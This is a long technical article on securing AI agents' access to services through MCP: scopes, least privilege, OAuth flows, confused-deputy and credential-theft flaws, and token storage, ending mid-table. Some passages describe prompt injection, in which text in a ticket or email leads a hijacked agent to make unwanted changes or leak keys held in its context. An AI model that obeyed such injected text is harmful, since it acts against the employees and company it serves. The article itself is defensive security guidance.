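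Delegation makes the audit trail harder to read. Ussery explains that a Slack app with user scopes acts as that user, so a colleague may see a message from an employee who never wrote it. If the agent has a separate account, the log shows that the agent acted, but not who asked it to. In its July 2026 guidance on least privilege for agents, Microsoft recommends that each log entry record the user's and the agent's identities, the role, the effective scope, the resource, the action and an identifier that links the agent's step to the tool call and to the service's own record. Without these details, an investigator may not be able to tell who authorized a tool call.

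When an employee leaves and the company disables their account, delegated access should end too. That is what the company wants for a personal assistant, but a support desk could lose its agent because the person who connected it resigned. A static key may keep working after the employee leaves if they created it in a service outside the company's central sign-in.

Slack's bot scopes remain active no matter who installed the app, which keeps the service running but can leave an agent with nobody responsible for it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a stated purpose and a named human owner. It advises against sharing a secret between agents, because sharing slows revocation and hides which agent acted.

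The same guidance describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix what it finds, and grants more access than the fix requires instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends defining roles by task, such as creating a draft ticket, and using different roles or tools for reading and writing. Deleting, exporting and changing privileges should require further approval. If a team broadens a role for one workflow, it should narrow the role again afterwards, as part of granting access per task.

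A separate identity in each service works well for the support agent. In Exchange, it gets `Application Mail.Read` over the support mailbox. In Slack, it gets a bot token with `chat:write` and membership in the billing channel. In Jira, it gets an account that can see only the support project, with permission to edit tickets and change their status but not to comment on or delete them. The edit permission also covers the ticket's text, so the MCP server's update tool should accept only a priority and a status.

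### Three places to enforce "read-only"

A "read-only" connection may mean that the token permits only reading, that the MCP server offers no tools for writing, or that the client asks the user before each change. The difference matters most if the token is stolen, because a thief can use it without going through the MCP server or the client, and then only the token's own permissions prevent writing.

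Of the three limits, only read-only scopes still hold if someone steals the token that the service accepts, because the service itself rejects write requests made with that token.

If an MCP server doesn't offer write tools, a hijacked agent can't write through that server. But if the server's own token still permits writing, someone who steals the token can use it to write to the service directly.

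Some of the most widely used connectors had this gap between what their tools needed and what their tokens allowed. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their listed tools needed, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading mail, but its permissions also allowed modifying and deleting it. Those permissions covered 50 methods (individual operations in the service's interface), when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional scope that increased the number of methods from 27 to 45, including ones that change and delete files. The vendors may have corrected these connectors since December 2025, but customers can check for themselves by comparing the consent page with the list of tools.

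Approval settings in the client are the easiest limit to remove. Zhu and colleagues found that clients ask for approval before every call, only before risky calls, once when the user connects the service, or never. The sample app in the documentation for Slack's MCP server passes along the user's token and sets `require_approval` to "never". One of the app's two ready-made prompts posts a message to the general channel in the user's name. These choices are reasonable in a demonstration, but developers copy sample code into their own apps.

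Some clients decide when to ask for approval based on tool annotations, which are labels an MCP server gives its own tools. For example, `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite data. The MCP specification describes annotations as hints that may not match what a tool does, and it requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can mark a deletion tool as read-only, and an honest developer can do so by mistake. Annotations are useful for sorting the tools of a server that the team already trusts, but a call shouldn't skip approval because of them, and they don't reduce the permissions of an overly broad token.

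When a service offers no scope narrow enough for an agent's task, as with a Gmail agent that drafts replies, the team has to rely on the MCP server and client to limit what the agent can do.

### Choosing scopes by calculation

Matching scopes to tools by hand is manageable for one mailbox but harder for a service like Slack, for which Zhu and colleagues counted 84 scopes and 247 methods. Scope names are also a poor guide to what each scope allows. In Google Calendar, the researchers found scopes that sound like narrower versions of another scope but allow more methods than it does.

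MiniScope, the system they built, calculates the choice. It takes from each service's documentation the list of methods that every scope permits. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. The agent then submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope solves an integer program, an optimization in which each variable is a whole number. Here the variable x(s) is 1 if the user grants scope s and 0 otherwise:

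```
minimize    sum over all scopes s of  cost(s) × x(s)
subject to  at least one granted scope permits each planned call
```

The program counts the methods each scope permits and chooses the scopes with the lowest total. Suppose one call works with scope A (5 methods) or scope C (8 methods), and another works with scope B (6 methods) or scope C. Taking the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, whose counts add up to 11. Scope C permits both calls with a count of 8, so the program chooses C. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods can be reached by more than one path through the hierarchy.

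MiniScope then asks the user to approve any permissions the agent doesn't already have. It checks each call against the approved permissions and adds the real credential only after that check, so the agent never holds it.

The researchers tested the system on requests that language models had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. When asked to choose the scopes themselves, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the narrowest sufficient set in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. Those models are a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the system's calculation adds only 1–6% to the running time, so there is little reason to leave the choice to a model.

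In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At the upper end, a real user might well stop reading the confirmation prompts. MiniScope also can't prevent misuse within a scope. If the user has approved sending Slack messages, a hijacked agent can send one to the wrong person.

### Tasks with no single smallest permission set

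MiniScope always returns an answer, but it may not be the only one that qualifies as the smallest. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The tables covered 23,852 Google methods and 22,305 pairings of a Microsoft Graph permission with an endpoint (an address to which programs send requests).

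Xu treats one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does. A task can therefore have no single least-privileged solution, because two sets can each be enough for the task and impossible to reduce, yet each allow something the other doesn't.

In Microsoft Graph, for example, `Application.ReadWrite.All` is enough to manage application registrations, the entries that give programs an identity in the organization. It reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change data. Combining `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` is also enough, and reaches 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change data. A team that mainly fears disclosure might prefer the first option, and one that fears tampering should prefer the combination. By default, MiniScope counts endpoints regardless of what they do, so it would favour `Application.ReadWrite.All`, even though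 that permission reaches more than seven times as many endpoints that change data. MiniScope also allows other ways of scoring permissions, so a team could give more weight to endpoints that change data.

Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had no single smallest set, depending on the type of access. Among Google tasks built around one kind of resource, the figure was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to Google's finer scopes. Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates describe the catalogues, not how often a working agent meets the problem. The tables also leave out limits on access to particular mailboxes or projects, which may matter more in practice than the choice between two scopes, as they did for the support agent's mail.

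When more than one permission is enough for a task, the options can differ widely in how much access they give. For example, either of two Microsoft Graph permissions lets an agent list and create OAuth permission grants without a signed-in user, but one reaches 11 endpoints and the other 355. Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its four-level privilege scale. In the two main types of access, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs had the same level. So did about 61% of pairs in which one permission plainly covered everything the other did. The scale is therefore too coarse to settle most comparisons of this kind.

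Xu also had six current models choose from lists that mixed minimal permission sets with larger ones. The models picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which would earn a nearly perfect score on existing tests of over-privilege. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, the list included another option that was no riskier than the model's choice on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. The measures were the number of operations allowed, how many of those operations change something, the number of services reached, and whether any administrative functions were included.

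In a separate test, all the options were minimal. The models picked the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permission names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each option allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The number of operations that can change data is also worth including, since a name such as `Directory.Read.All` doesn't show how much it covers.

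## Connecting the agent through MCP authorization

Scopes such as `chat:write` limit what an MCP server can do at the service. An MCP server can also define its own scopes, which limit what each client can do through it. MCP's authorization rules govern the connection between the client and the server, but not the credential the server uses to access the service.

Suppose the support desk's ticket server runs remotely, requires a token from every caller, and defines two scopes, `tickets:read` and `tickets:write`. An employee asks the support agent, which has never connected to this server, to summarize the open tickets.

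### From the first refusal to the first call

The client sends its first request without a token, and the server refuses it. In the format that the Model Context Protocol specification gives for the revision of 28 July 2026, the exchange looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets-mcp.example.com
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_tickets

HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
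  resource_metadata="https://tickets-mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="tickets:read"
```

The status code 401 means that the request had no valid token. The header contains the scope this request needs and the address of a metadata file, which the client downloads next:

```
{"resource": "https://tickets-mcp.example.com",
 "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
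 "scopes_supported": ["tickets:read"]}
```

Once the client has identified the authorization server, it downloads a second file from that server. The file contains the address of the consent page, the address of the token endpoint (where the client will exchange a code for a token), and the issuer identifier, a URL that identifies the authorization server.

So far, the client has been following addresses from a server it has no reason to trust. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious MCP server can supply addresses inside the client's own network. One of them, 169.254.169.254, is where cloud providers serve credentials to programs running on their machines. A host that runs in a data centre should block private addresses during discovery and check every redirect. The client must also refuse to open a consent page whose address starts with `javascript:` or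 another scheme that could run code.

Next, the client needs an ID that the authorization server recognizes. It can get one in three ways:

- **Pre-registration:** an administrator has already registered the client by hand.
- **Client ID Metadata Document:** the client uses a web address as its ID, and the authorization server downloads a file from that address with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses.
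- **Dynamic client registration:** the client submits its own details and receives an ID immediately. The July revision deprecated this method but kept it for older authorization servers.

Dynamic registration often lets anyone register a client with whatever details they choose. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found registration flaws in 96.6% of the 119 servers it tested. One flaw lets an attacker register a client with a redirect address they control, then collect the authorization code of anyone who approves the client. The study tested only servers that allowed dynamic registration, so the figure doesn't describe MCP servers in general.

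A metadata document ties the client to a domain, so an authorization server can accept only clients from domains on a list. But the document can't prove which program is running on the user's computer. Desktop clients usually receive the authorization code at a "localhost" address on the same machine. A malicious program on that machine can present the real client's ID and listen on its own port, and the consent page will show the real client's name. Under the specification, authorization servers should display an extra warning for localhost addresses.

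The July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to store their registration credentials by issuer and never use them with another authorization server. If the ticket server moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

The client then opens the consent page in the employee's browser. Its address contains the details of the request, here split over several lines and without the encoding that browsers need:

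```
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agent.example.com/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://agent.example.com/callback
  &scope=tickets:read
  &resource=https://tickets-mcp.example.com
  &code_challenge=HASH_OF_VERIFIER
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=RANDOM_VALUE
```

The `resource` parameter names the server that the token is for. The `code_challenge` belongs to Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which protects the authorization code on its way back through the browser. Before opening the page, the client generates a random string called the code verifier and includes only its hash in the address:

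```
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))
```

To exchange the code for a token, the client has to send the verifier itself. The authorization server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code can't work out the verifier from the hash, so the code is useless to them. This protection fails if the authorization server accepts requests without a challenge or lets clients use the unhashed verifier as the challenge. Zhou and colleagues tested for both weaknesses and found one of these or an inadequate consent page on 85.7% of the servers.

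After the employee approves, the browser returns to the client with the code and, usually, an `iss` value that identifies the authorization server. Before sending the code anywhere, the client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. The two must match exactly, including any trailing slash.

This check guards against mix-up attacks. A client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to trick the client into sending them an authorization code issued by a legitimate server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client would send the attacker the verifier along with the code.

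The July revision requires clients to check `iss` when they receive it, but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the response only if the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server sends it. Otherwise, the client continues without this protection. According to the Model Context Protocol, a later revision is expected to make sending `iss` mandatory.

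Finally, the client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` value to the token endpoint and receives an access token, sometimes with a refresh token. It then repeats the original request with the access token in the `Authorization` header, and the ticket server returns the open tickets. Earlier revisions required the client and server to exchange an `initialize` message first, but Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that the July revision removed this step.

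Some servers still need to keep state between calls, such as a half-finished export. They give the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument in later calls. The server has to check that the handle belongs to the user named in the token, or anyone who guesses or copies the handle could access another employee's export.

### Raising the scopes later

The agent now has a token that only permits reading. When the employee asks it to mark a ticket urgent, the server refuses again, this time with a different code:

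```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets-mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer READ_ONLY_TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_ticket

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="tickets:write",
  resource_metadata="https://tickets-mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  error_description="Changing a ticket requires write permission"
```

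The 403 status code means the token is valid but doesn't permit this action. The client adds `tickets:write` to the scopes it requested before, sends the employee back to the consent page, and repeats the call with the new token. The specification calls this step-up authorization. The client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as final. An agent that works without a user may simply give up.

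A server should use one response to name all the scopes an operation needs, so the employee doesn't have to approve them one at a time. The Model Context Protocol also recommends adding related scopes that are often used together. On a server with a separate comment scope, the agent might then ask for permission to comment when it only needed to change a priority. The protocol also allows servers to name only the scopes the operation needs, which is the better choice for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

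Step-up authorization gives the employee a chance to stop a hijacked agent, but the consent page shows the scope, not the call that triggered the request. The employee sees the same page whether they asked for a change or text in a customer's ticket made the agent attempt it. An employee who asked only for a summary should decline the request.

Step-up doesn't change the upstream credential. If that is an administrator's key, only the ticket server's own code enforces `tickets:read`.

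### Two rules that widen access

When a 401 response doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope in `scopes_supported`. If the ticket server's operator omits the scope from the header and lists `tickets:read`, `tickets:write`, `tickets:export` and `tickets:delete` in the metadata file, an employee who only wants a summary will be asked to approve all four.

The Model Context Protocol has clients request all the scopes in `scopes_supported` because they are general-purpose programs and usually don't know enough about a server to choose among its scopes. Requesting them all lets the authorization server and the user decide which to grant, and avoids repeated consent pages. The specification intends `scopes_supported` to list only the scopes needed for basic use, but the best-practices page says that publishing every scope there is a common mistake.

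The rule also relies on users to narrow the request, but many consent pages only let them accept or decline the whole list. The sample page in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* is better because it has a checkbox for each scope, but all the boxes are ticked by default, and an employee in a hurry will probably leave them that way.

An operator can avoid the problem by naming the scope in every 401 response and keeping the metadata list short. A team connecting to someone else's server can read the `scope` value in the consent page's URL before approving. If that value is too broad and the client lets the team set scopes, the team can request fewer.

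Under the second rule, clients should add each new scope to the ones they already requested. Suppose the agent reads tickets on Monday, updates one on Tuesday and exports a batch on Thursday. On Friday it only needs to read, but its token still permits updates and exports, so anyone who steals the token can do those too.

The rule exists because a 403 response may list only the scopes for the current operation. If the client requested `tickets:write` alone, the new token might no longer permit reading, and the next search would send the employee back to the consent page. Having the client track its granted scopes also means the server doesn't have to store them.

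The step-up flow has no step for removing a scope when the work is done. The specification recommends combining scopes but doesn't require it, so a client could keep a read-only token for everyday work and get a separate one for the export. Otherwise, the team has to disconnect the agent periodically and let it start again with the basic scopes.

### A token accepted by the wrong server

Suppose a contractor also runs an MCP server for the company that summarizes meetings. The same authorization server issues tokens for the meeting server and the ticket server, and both use a scope called `read`. Whenever an employee's agent requests a summary, the contractor's machine receives a valid token. An intruder on that machine copies the token and sends it to the ticket server. If the ticket server checks only the signature, expiry time and scope, it accepts the token, and the intruder can read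 tickets as that employee.

The audience check prevents this. The relevant part of the stolen token might look like this:

```
{"iss": "https://auth.example.com",
 "aud": "https://meetings-mcp.example.com",
 "scope": "read"}
```

The authorization server set the token's audience, `aud`, from the `resource` value in the client's request. Since `aud` contains the meeting server's address, the ticket server must reject the token with a 401.

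Audience binding requires the client to send `resource`, the authorization server to record it in the token, and the MCP server to check it. Gupta notes in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that audience-bound tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025. However, Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the binding works only if the authorization server supports it, and many companies chose theirs long before MCP existed. A team can test its setup by sending the meeting server's token to the ticket server. If the ticket server returns anything but a 401, it isn't ready for use.

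Some MCP servers forward the client's token to the service, a practice called token passthrough, despite the ban on it. This works only if the client holds a token that the ticket system accepts. A thief who gets that token can call the ticket system directly, without being limited to the priority and status that the update tool accepts.

Passthrough also makes an incident harder to investigate. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart because it can't read their tokens, and the ticket system's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can also send requests through it using tokens stolen elsewhere.

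### Proxy servers and the confused deputy

Many services don't let unknown MCP clients register. An MCP server for such a service is registered once, by hand, and uses the same client ID with the service for every user and MCP client. Model Context Protocol calls this kind of server a proxy server. This arrangement risks the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate access for the attacker.

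Suppose the support desk reaches its chat service through a proxy:

1. An employee connects the support agent and approves access on the chat service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that this employee approved the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and gives a redirect address they control.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts the authorization flow for the attacker's client.
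4. The employee clicks it. The proxy sends the browser to the chat service, which finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the chat service through the proxy as that employee.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the flow and knows the verifier. The audience check doesn't help either, since the token is meant for the proxy.

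The proxy itself must get the user's consent for each client. Before it sends a user to the chat service, it must check whether that user has already approved the client. If not, it must show its own page with the client's name, the scopes requested at the chat service, and the address that will receive the code. The employee in the example would then see an unfamiliar client and address instead of nothing. Cloudflare's library reuses an approval only if the client, redirect address and scopes are the same, so the user must approve again if a client later requests more scopes.

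CIRCL's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes this flaw in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. Microsoft's Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so the FastMCP server acted as the authorization server for its clients. According to the security company Miggo, the server didn't check whether the user had consented to the specific client. Version 2.13.0 of FastMCP fixed this.

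The security company Mondoo describes another FastMCP flaw, in which the attacker gave the consent. The attacker connected a malicious client, approved it on the proxy's page, and copied the GitHub address that came next. A victim who had already approved the proxy on GitHub could open that address without seeing a prompt. The proxy didn't check that the person returning from GitHub was the one who had consented. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, the proxy must set a cookie only after the user approves the client, and must check for that cookie, which the victim's browser wouldn't have, when the browser returns.

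Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers, 81 of which also acted as clients of an outside service. Some required PKCE from their own clients but didn't use it with the outside service. Others put the final redirect address in a value that an attacker could edit, which could send the authorization code to the wrong place.

### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

A client that starts with the wrong authorization server can have its credentials stolen even if it follows every step correctly. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports such a flaw, citing the maintainers' advisory and Cycode, the security firm that found it.

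The affected versions didn't always validate the authorization server details that the MCP server supplied. A malicious MCP server could direct the client to an authorization server run by the attacker, or supply metadata that listed the real authorization server but gave the attacker's address as the token endpoint. The client then sent its client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker, who could exchange them for a token at the real service. Cycode carried out the whole attack in a test.

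OAuth already had a rule against this. Billieres, who describes the same kind of weakness, points to the standard for authorization server metadata, which requires the issuer in the file to match the authorization server the client meant to contact. The later `iss` comparison can't make up for skipping this check, because the client may be comparing `iss` with a value the attacker supplied.

A "yes" in a feature table can therefore be misleading. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), which the company last checked on 31 July, lists version 2.0.0 as the only client in its comparison that validates the issuer, but that version is among those affected.

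The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. It exposes programs that use the kit as an MCP client over HTTP, hold credentials for a real authorization server, and can connect to MCP servers their operators don't control. MCP servers built with the kit, local clients, and clients that attach their own tokens aren't affected.

Upgrading isn't enough for agents that sign in without a person present. Programs that use `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` or `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` must also name the authorization server to which their credentials belong:

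```
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    # existing settings stay here
    issuer="https://auth.example.com",
)
```

Without this setting, even the fixed versions go wherever the MCP server points them. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning, but Python hides that type of warning by default. The older `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` doesn't have the setting, so developers have to switch to one of the other two.

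The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for agents that sign in on their own, and 6.5 where a person has to approve. The person is unlikely to notice anything, because the consent page is the real one. After upgrading, operators should clear the stored client registrations once, since the old ones aren't tied to an authorization server. If the client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should also replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

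### How the rules changed

A server's age gives a rough idea of which protections it may lack. The table draws on Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), on Zhou and colleagues for the first four revisions, and on the Model Context Protocol changelog for the last.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization rules |
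| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, and dynamic registration as a recommendation |
| 18 June 2025 | Metadata file that names the authorization server, `resource` parameter, audience checks |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred, dynamic registration as a fallback |
| 28 July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated, `iss` comparison required of clients, client credentials tied to one issuer |

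Dhamsania warns that any server from MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. For example, a server that follows only the March 2025 rules might use OAuth and PKCE correctly and still accept a token meant for another server.

The operator of an old server may be slow to update it or have stopped maintaining it. In that case, a company can put its MCP servers behind a gateway that rejects every call without a valid token for the right audience, a remedy Dhamsania attributes to Microsoft's guidance. The gateway can also record each server's tool descriptions and raise an alarm if they change. It protects an old server only if nobody can reach that server by another route.

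### Approval by the employer's identity provider

An employee who connects an agent to ten MCP servers may have to approve ten consent pages, and the company's administrators may never know about them. An optional MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves these approvals to the employer's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to work applications.

The employee signs in to the host through the identity provider, and the client receives a signed identity token. When the agent needs the ticket server, the client sends this token back to the identity provider and requests a grant for that server and specific scopes. The identity provider checks the company's policy on which employees may use which clients, servers and scopes. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider returns a short-lived signed grant. The client sends the grant to the ticket server's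 authorization server, which verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token. The employee doesn't see a separate consent page for the ticket server.

Administrators can use this to block a server for everyone or to allow only `tickets:read`. When they disable an employee's account, the client can't get new grants for that person, though existing tokens work until they expire or someone revokes them. But a mistake in the policy affects the whole company at once, and no employee sees a consent page that might reveal it. The policy also doesn't limit the MCP server's upstream credential.

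The host, the identity provider and the MCP server's authorization server must all support the extension. MCP's authorization extensions are optional, so a server can fully comply with the core specification without supporting this one. In March, Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026) described enterprise authentication and authorization for MCP as a work in progress, so a company should test all three components together before relying on them.

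### What MCP leaves to others

In May 2026, the NSA criticized MCP's access control, noting that many servers omit authentication and that MCP leaves it to developers to link a session to an identity. Clients and servers also have no standard way to exchange role permissions when they connect, which makes it hard to verify the boundaries between tasks or services. A server that a user has approved can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without further approval. The NSA also objected that MCP doesn't mandate token expiry or rotation.

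Most of the NSA's criticism of the November 2025 revision still applies. The July changes mainly help a client confirm which authorization server it is dealing with. Authorization is still optional, and a server that uses it can still define a single scope that covers everything. Since March 2025, MCP has had a standard way for callers to prove who they are to servers that choose to use it. Dhamsania's stronger criticism, that MCP never standardized this, was true only of the first revision.

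MCP also cannot change which scopes a service offers. No Gmail scope restricts access to a single label, so an MCP server that offers access to only one label has to enforce that limit in its own code.

That code may have flaws of its own. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* points out that MCP leaves developers to decide how a server stores its credentials and what privileges the server has at the service it connects to. The company reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products. The Apache Doris server verified each caller's token and had a component for checking queries, but an attacker could still insert database commands. A flaw in the Apache Pinot server received the maximum severity score of 10.

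Even without such flaws, MCP provides no way to check whether the user wanted a permitted call. If text in a ticket makes the support agent close every other ticket in the project, the server will accept the calls as long as the token includes `tickets:write`.

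## Keeping tokens out of files, logs and the model's context

OAuth defines how a client gets and renews a token, but it doesn't provide a safe place to store the token between requests, as SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* points out. MCP largely leaves the choice of storage to developers. Anyone who can read the file containing a token can use it, even if the token has narrow scopes and the right audience.

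### Where credentials end up

Suppose an employee creates a static key for the ticket system and pastes it into the configuration file of a local MCP server. When the host starts the server, it passes the key in an environment variable. A nightly backup copies the file. When the connection fails, the employee pastes the whole file into the chat and asks the agent what is wrong. This sends the key to the model and saves it in the chat history. Later, a colleague commits the project folder to a repository. Nobody meant to share the key, but it is now in at least five places.

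| Place | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Configuration or `.env` file | Programs running under the user's account, including malware and an agent with a terminal. Other accounts, if the file's permissions allow it. Anyone who can open the backups. |
| Environment variable | The MCP server and the programs it starts, often other programs under the same account, and anyone who may inspect the container |
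| Chat history and the model's context | The model's provider, anyone who can open the saved conversation, and any tool to which the model passes the text |
| Tool output and error messages | The model, and then everyone who can read the chat history |
| Logs | Administrators, support staff and the company that hosts the logs |
| Repository | Everyone with access to it, including to its old versions, or anyone at all if it is public |

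Common password-stealing programs already search the application folders where Claude Desktop and the code editor VS Code keep their settings, as Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) note in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study by the identity company Okta. Running the server in a container doesn't hide the key, because `docker inspect` can display the container's environment variables. Passing the key in a web address, as some services require, creates another copy, because servers routinely log the addresses they receive.

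*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents that a healthcare technology company was running in production. One agent's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens, contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub. Every program started from that terminal would have received all 12. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

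A key on a developer's machine also tends to have several copies, so deleting it from one file probably doesn't remove it from the machine. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed what a malicious software package had collected from 6,943 machines. The package had collected 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers, so the results may differ for office laptops.

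A key in the model's context is exposed even if every file is secure, because an attacker can inject text that tells the model to repeat the key or pass it to a tool. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security weaknesses, puts "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure" first in its MCP Top 10, which is still in beta. The entry covers hardcoded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets in model memory or protocol logs, and names prompt injection and debug traces as ways to retrieve them. Telling the model to keep the key secret doesn't protect it, so the key shouldn't be in the prompt, tool descriptions or tool results. If someone has pasted a key into a chat, the safest course is to treat it as leaked and replace it.

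### How often people write keys into files

Three companies have tried to measure the problem. All three sell products for finding or managing credentials, so they benefit from alarming results.

In the most recent study, from September 2026, Hush Security examined about 82,000 configuration files in public GitHub repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. The company found a real-looking credential written directly into 12% of the files' "credential slots", which are fields such as environment values or authentication headers. The other slots were empty or held prompts, placeholders, or references to environment variables or secret managers.

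To tell secrets from ordinary text, the researchers used known key formats and Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a string's characters are:

```
H = − sum over each different character c of  p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 bits per character, while a string of 16 different characters scores 4. Randomly generated keys score high, but a password a person made up may not. The researchers also considered field names, length and character patterns. Searching only for known formats would have missed the 55% of hardcoded secrets that had none. A team that scans its own repositories only for recognizable GitHub or Slack tokens could miss just as many.

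Hush didn't test any of the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. It treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search skips forks, covers only default branches and limits the results of each query. Hush also checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243, about 3%, somebody had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history.

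Of the leaked credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organization, account, workspace or database. Of the leaked credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default.

GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It tested those it could, and 2,117, or 8.8% of the total, worked when it found them. The true number of working secrets is probably higher, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret and an outsider usually can't check a password for an internal database. The company warns customers not to ignore a secret just because no test exists for it.

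GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides. Some tell users to put the key in the command that starts the server, as in `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY`, or in a JSON file that developers then commit with their code. On many systems, other users can also see the command used to start a program while it is running, including any key in it.

An earlier study for the company Astrix, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), used a language model to classify the credentials that MCP servers ask for, based on README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 53% of the servers relied on static keys, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model classified the credentials of another 26.4% as "unknown". Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600 servers rather than the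 headline figure of more than 5,200. The sample also favoured popular projects.

These percentages can't be compared as a trend because each has a different denominator. Hush's 12% is a share of fields in configuration files, GitGuardian's 8.8% is a share of leaked secrets, and Astrix's 53% is a share of server projects. A server can require a static key that nobody leaks. GitGuardian also searched commits as developers published them during 2025, whereas Hush mainly searched the current versions of files. None of the studies covers private repositories or laptops, where most company credentials are. The figures show that thousands of working credentials have leaked through MCP files, and that many servers were designed around keys that are easy to leak.

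### What local clients do with tokens

In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits examined how MCP programs stored keys on users' machines. It found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let every account on the machine read it. Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs with the same permissions. Two months later, Winterford and colleagues also found these permissions on the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code.

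A community-made server for the design tool Figma combined several of these mistakes. It accepted the user's token through a tool call, so the token passed through the conversation. It then saved the token in a file that other accounts could read and, on some machines, change. An attacker who could change the file could insert a token for their own Figma account, and the user might then unknowingly save confidential designs to the attacker's account.

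Storage has improved unevenly since then. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools in May 2026. The table combines its findings with the vendors' own descriptions and SecretSpec's later check of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Client | Where it keeps MCP credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | OAuth tokens in the encrypted Keychain on macOS, and in an unencrypted file that only the owner can read on Linux |
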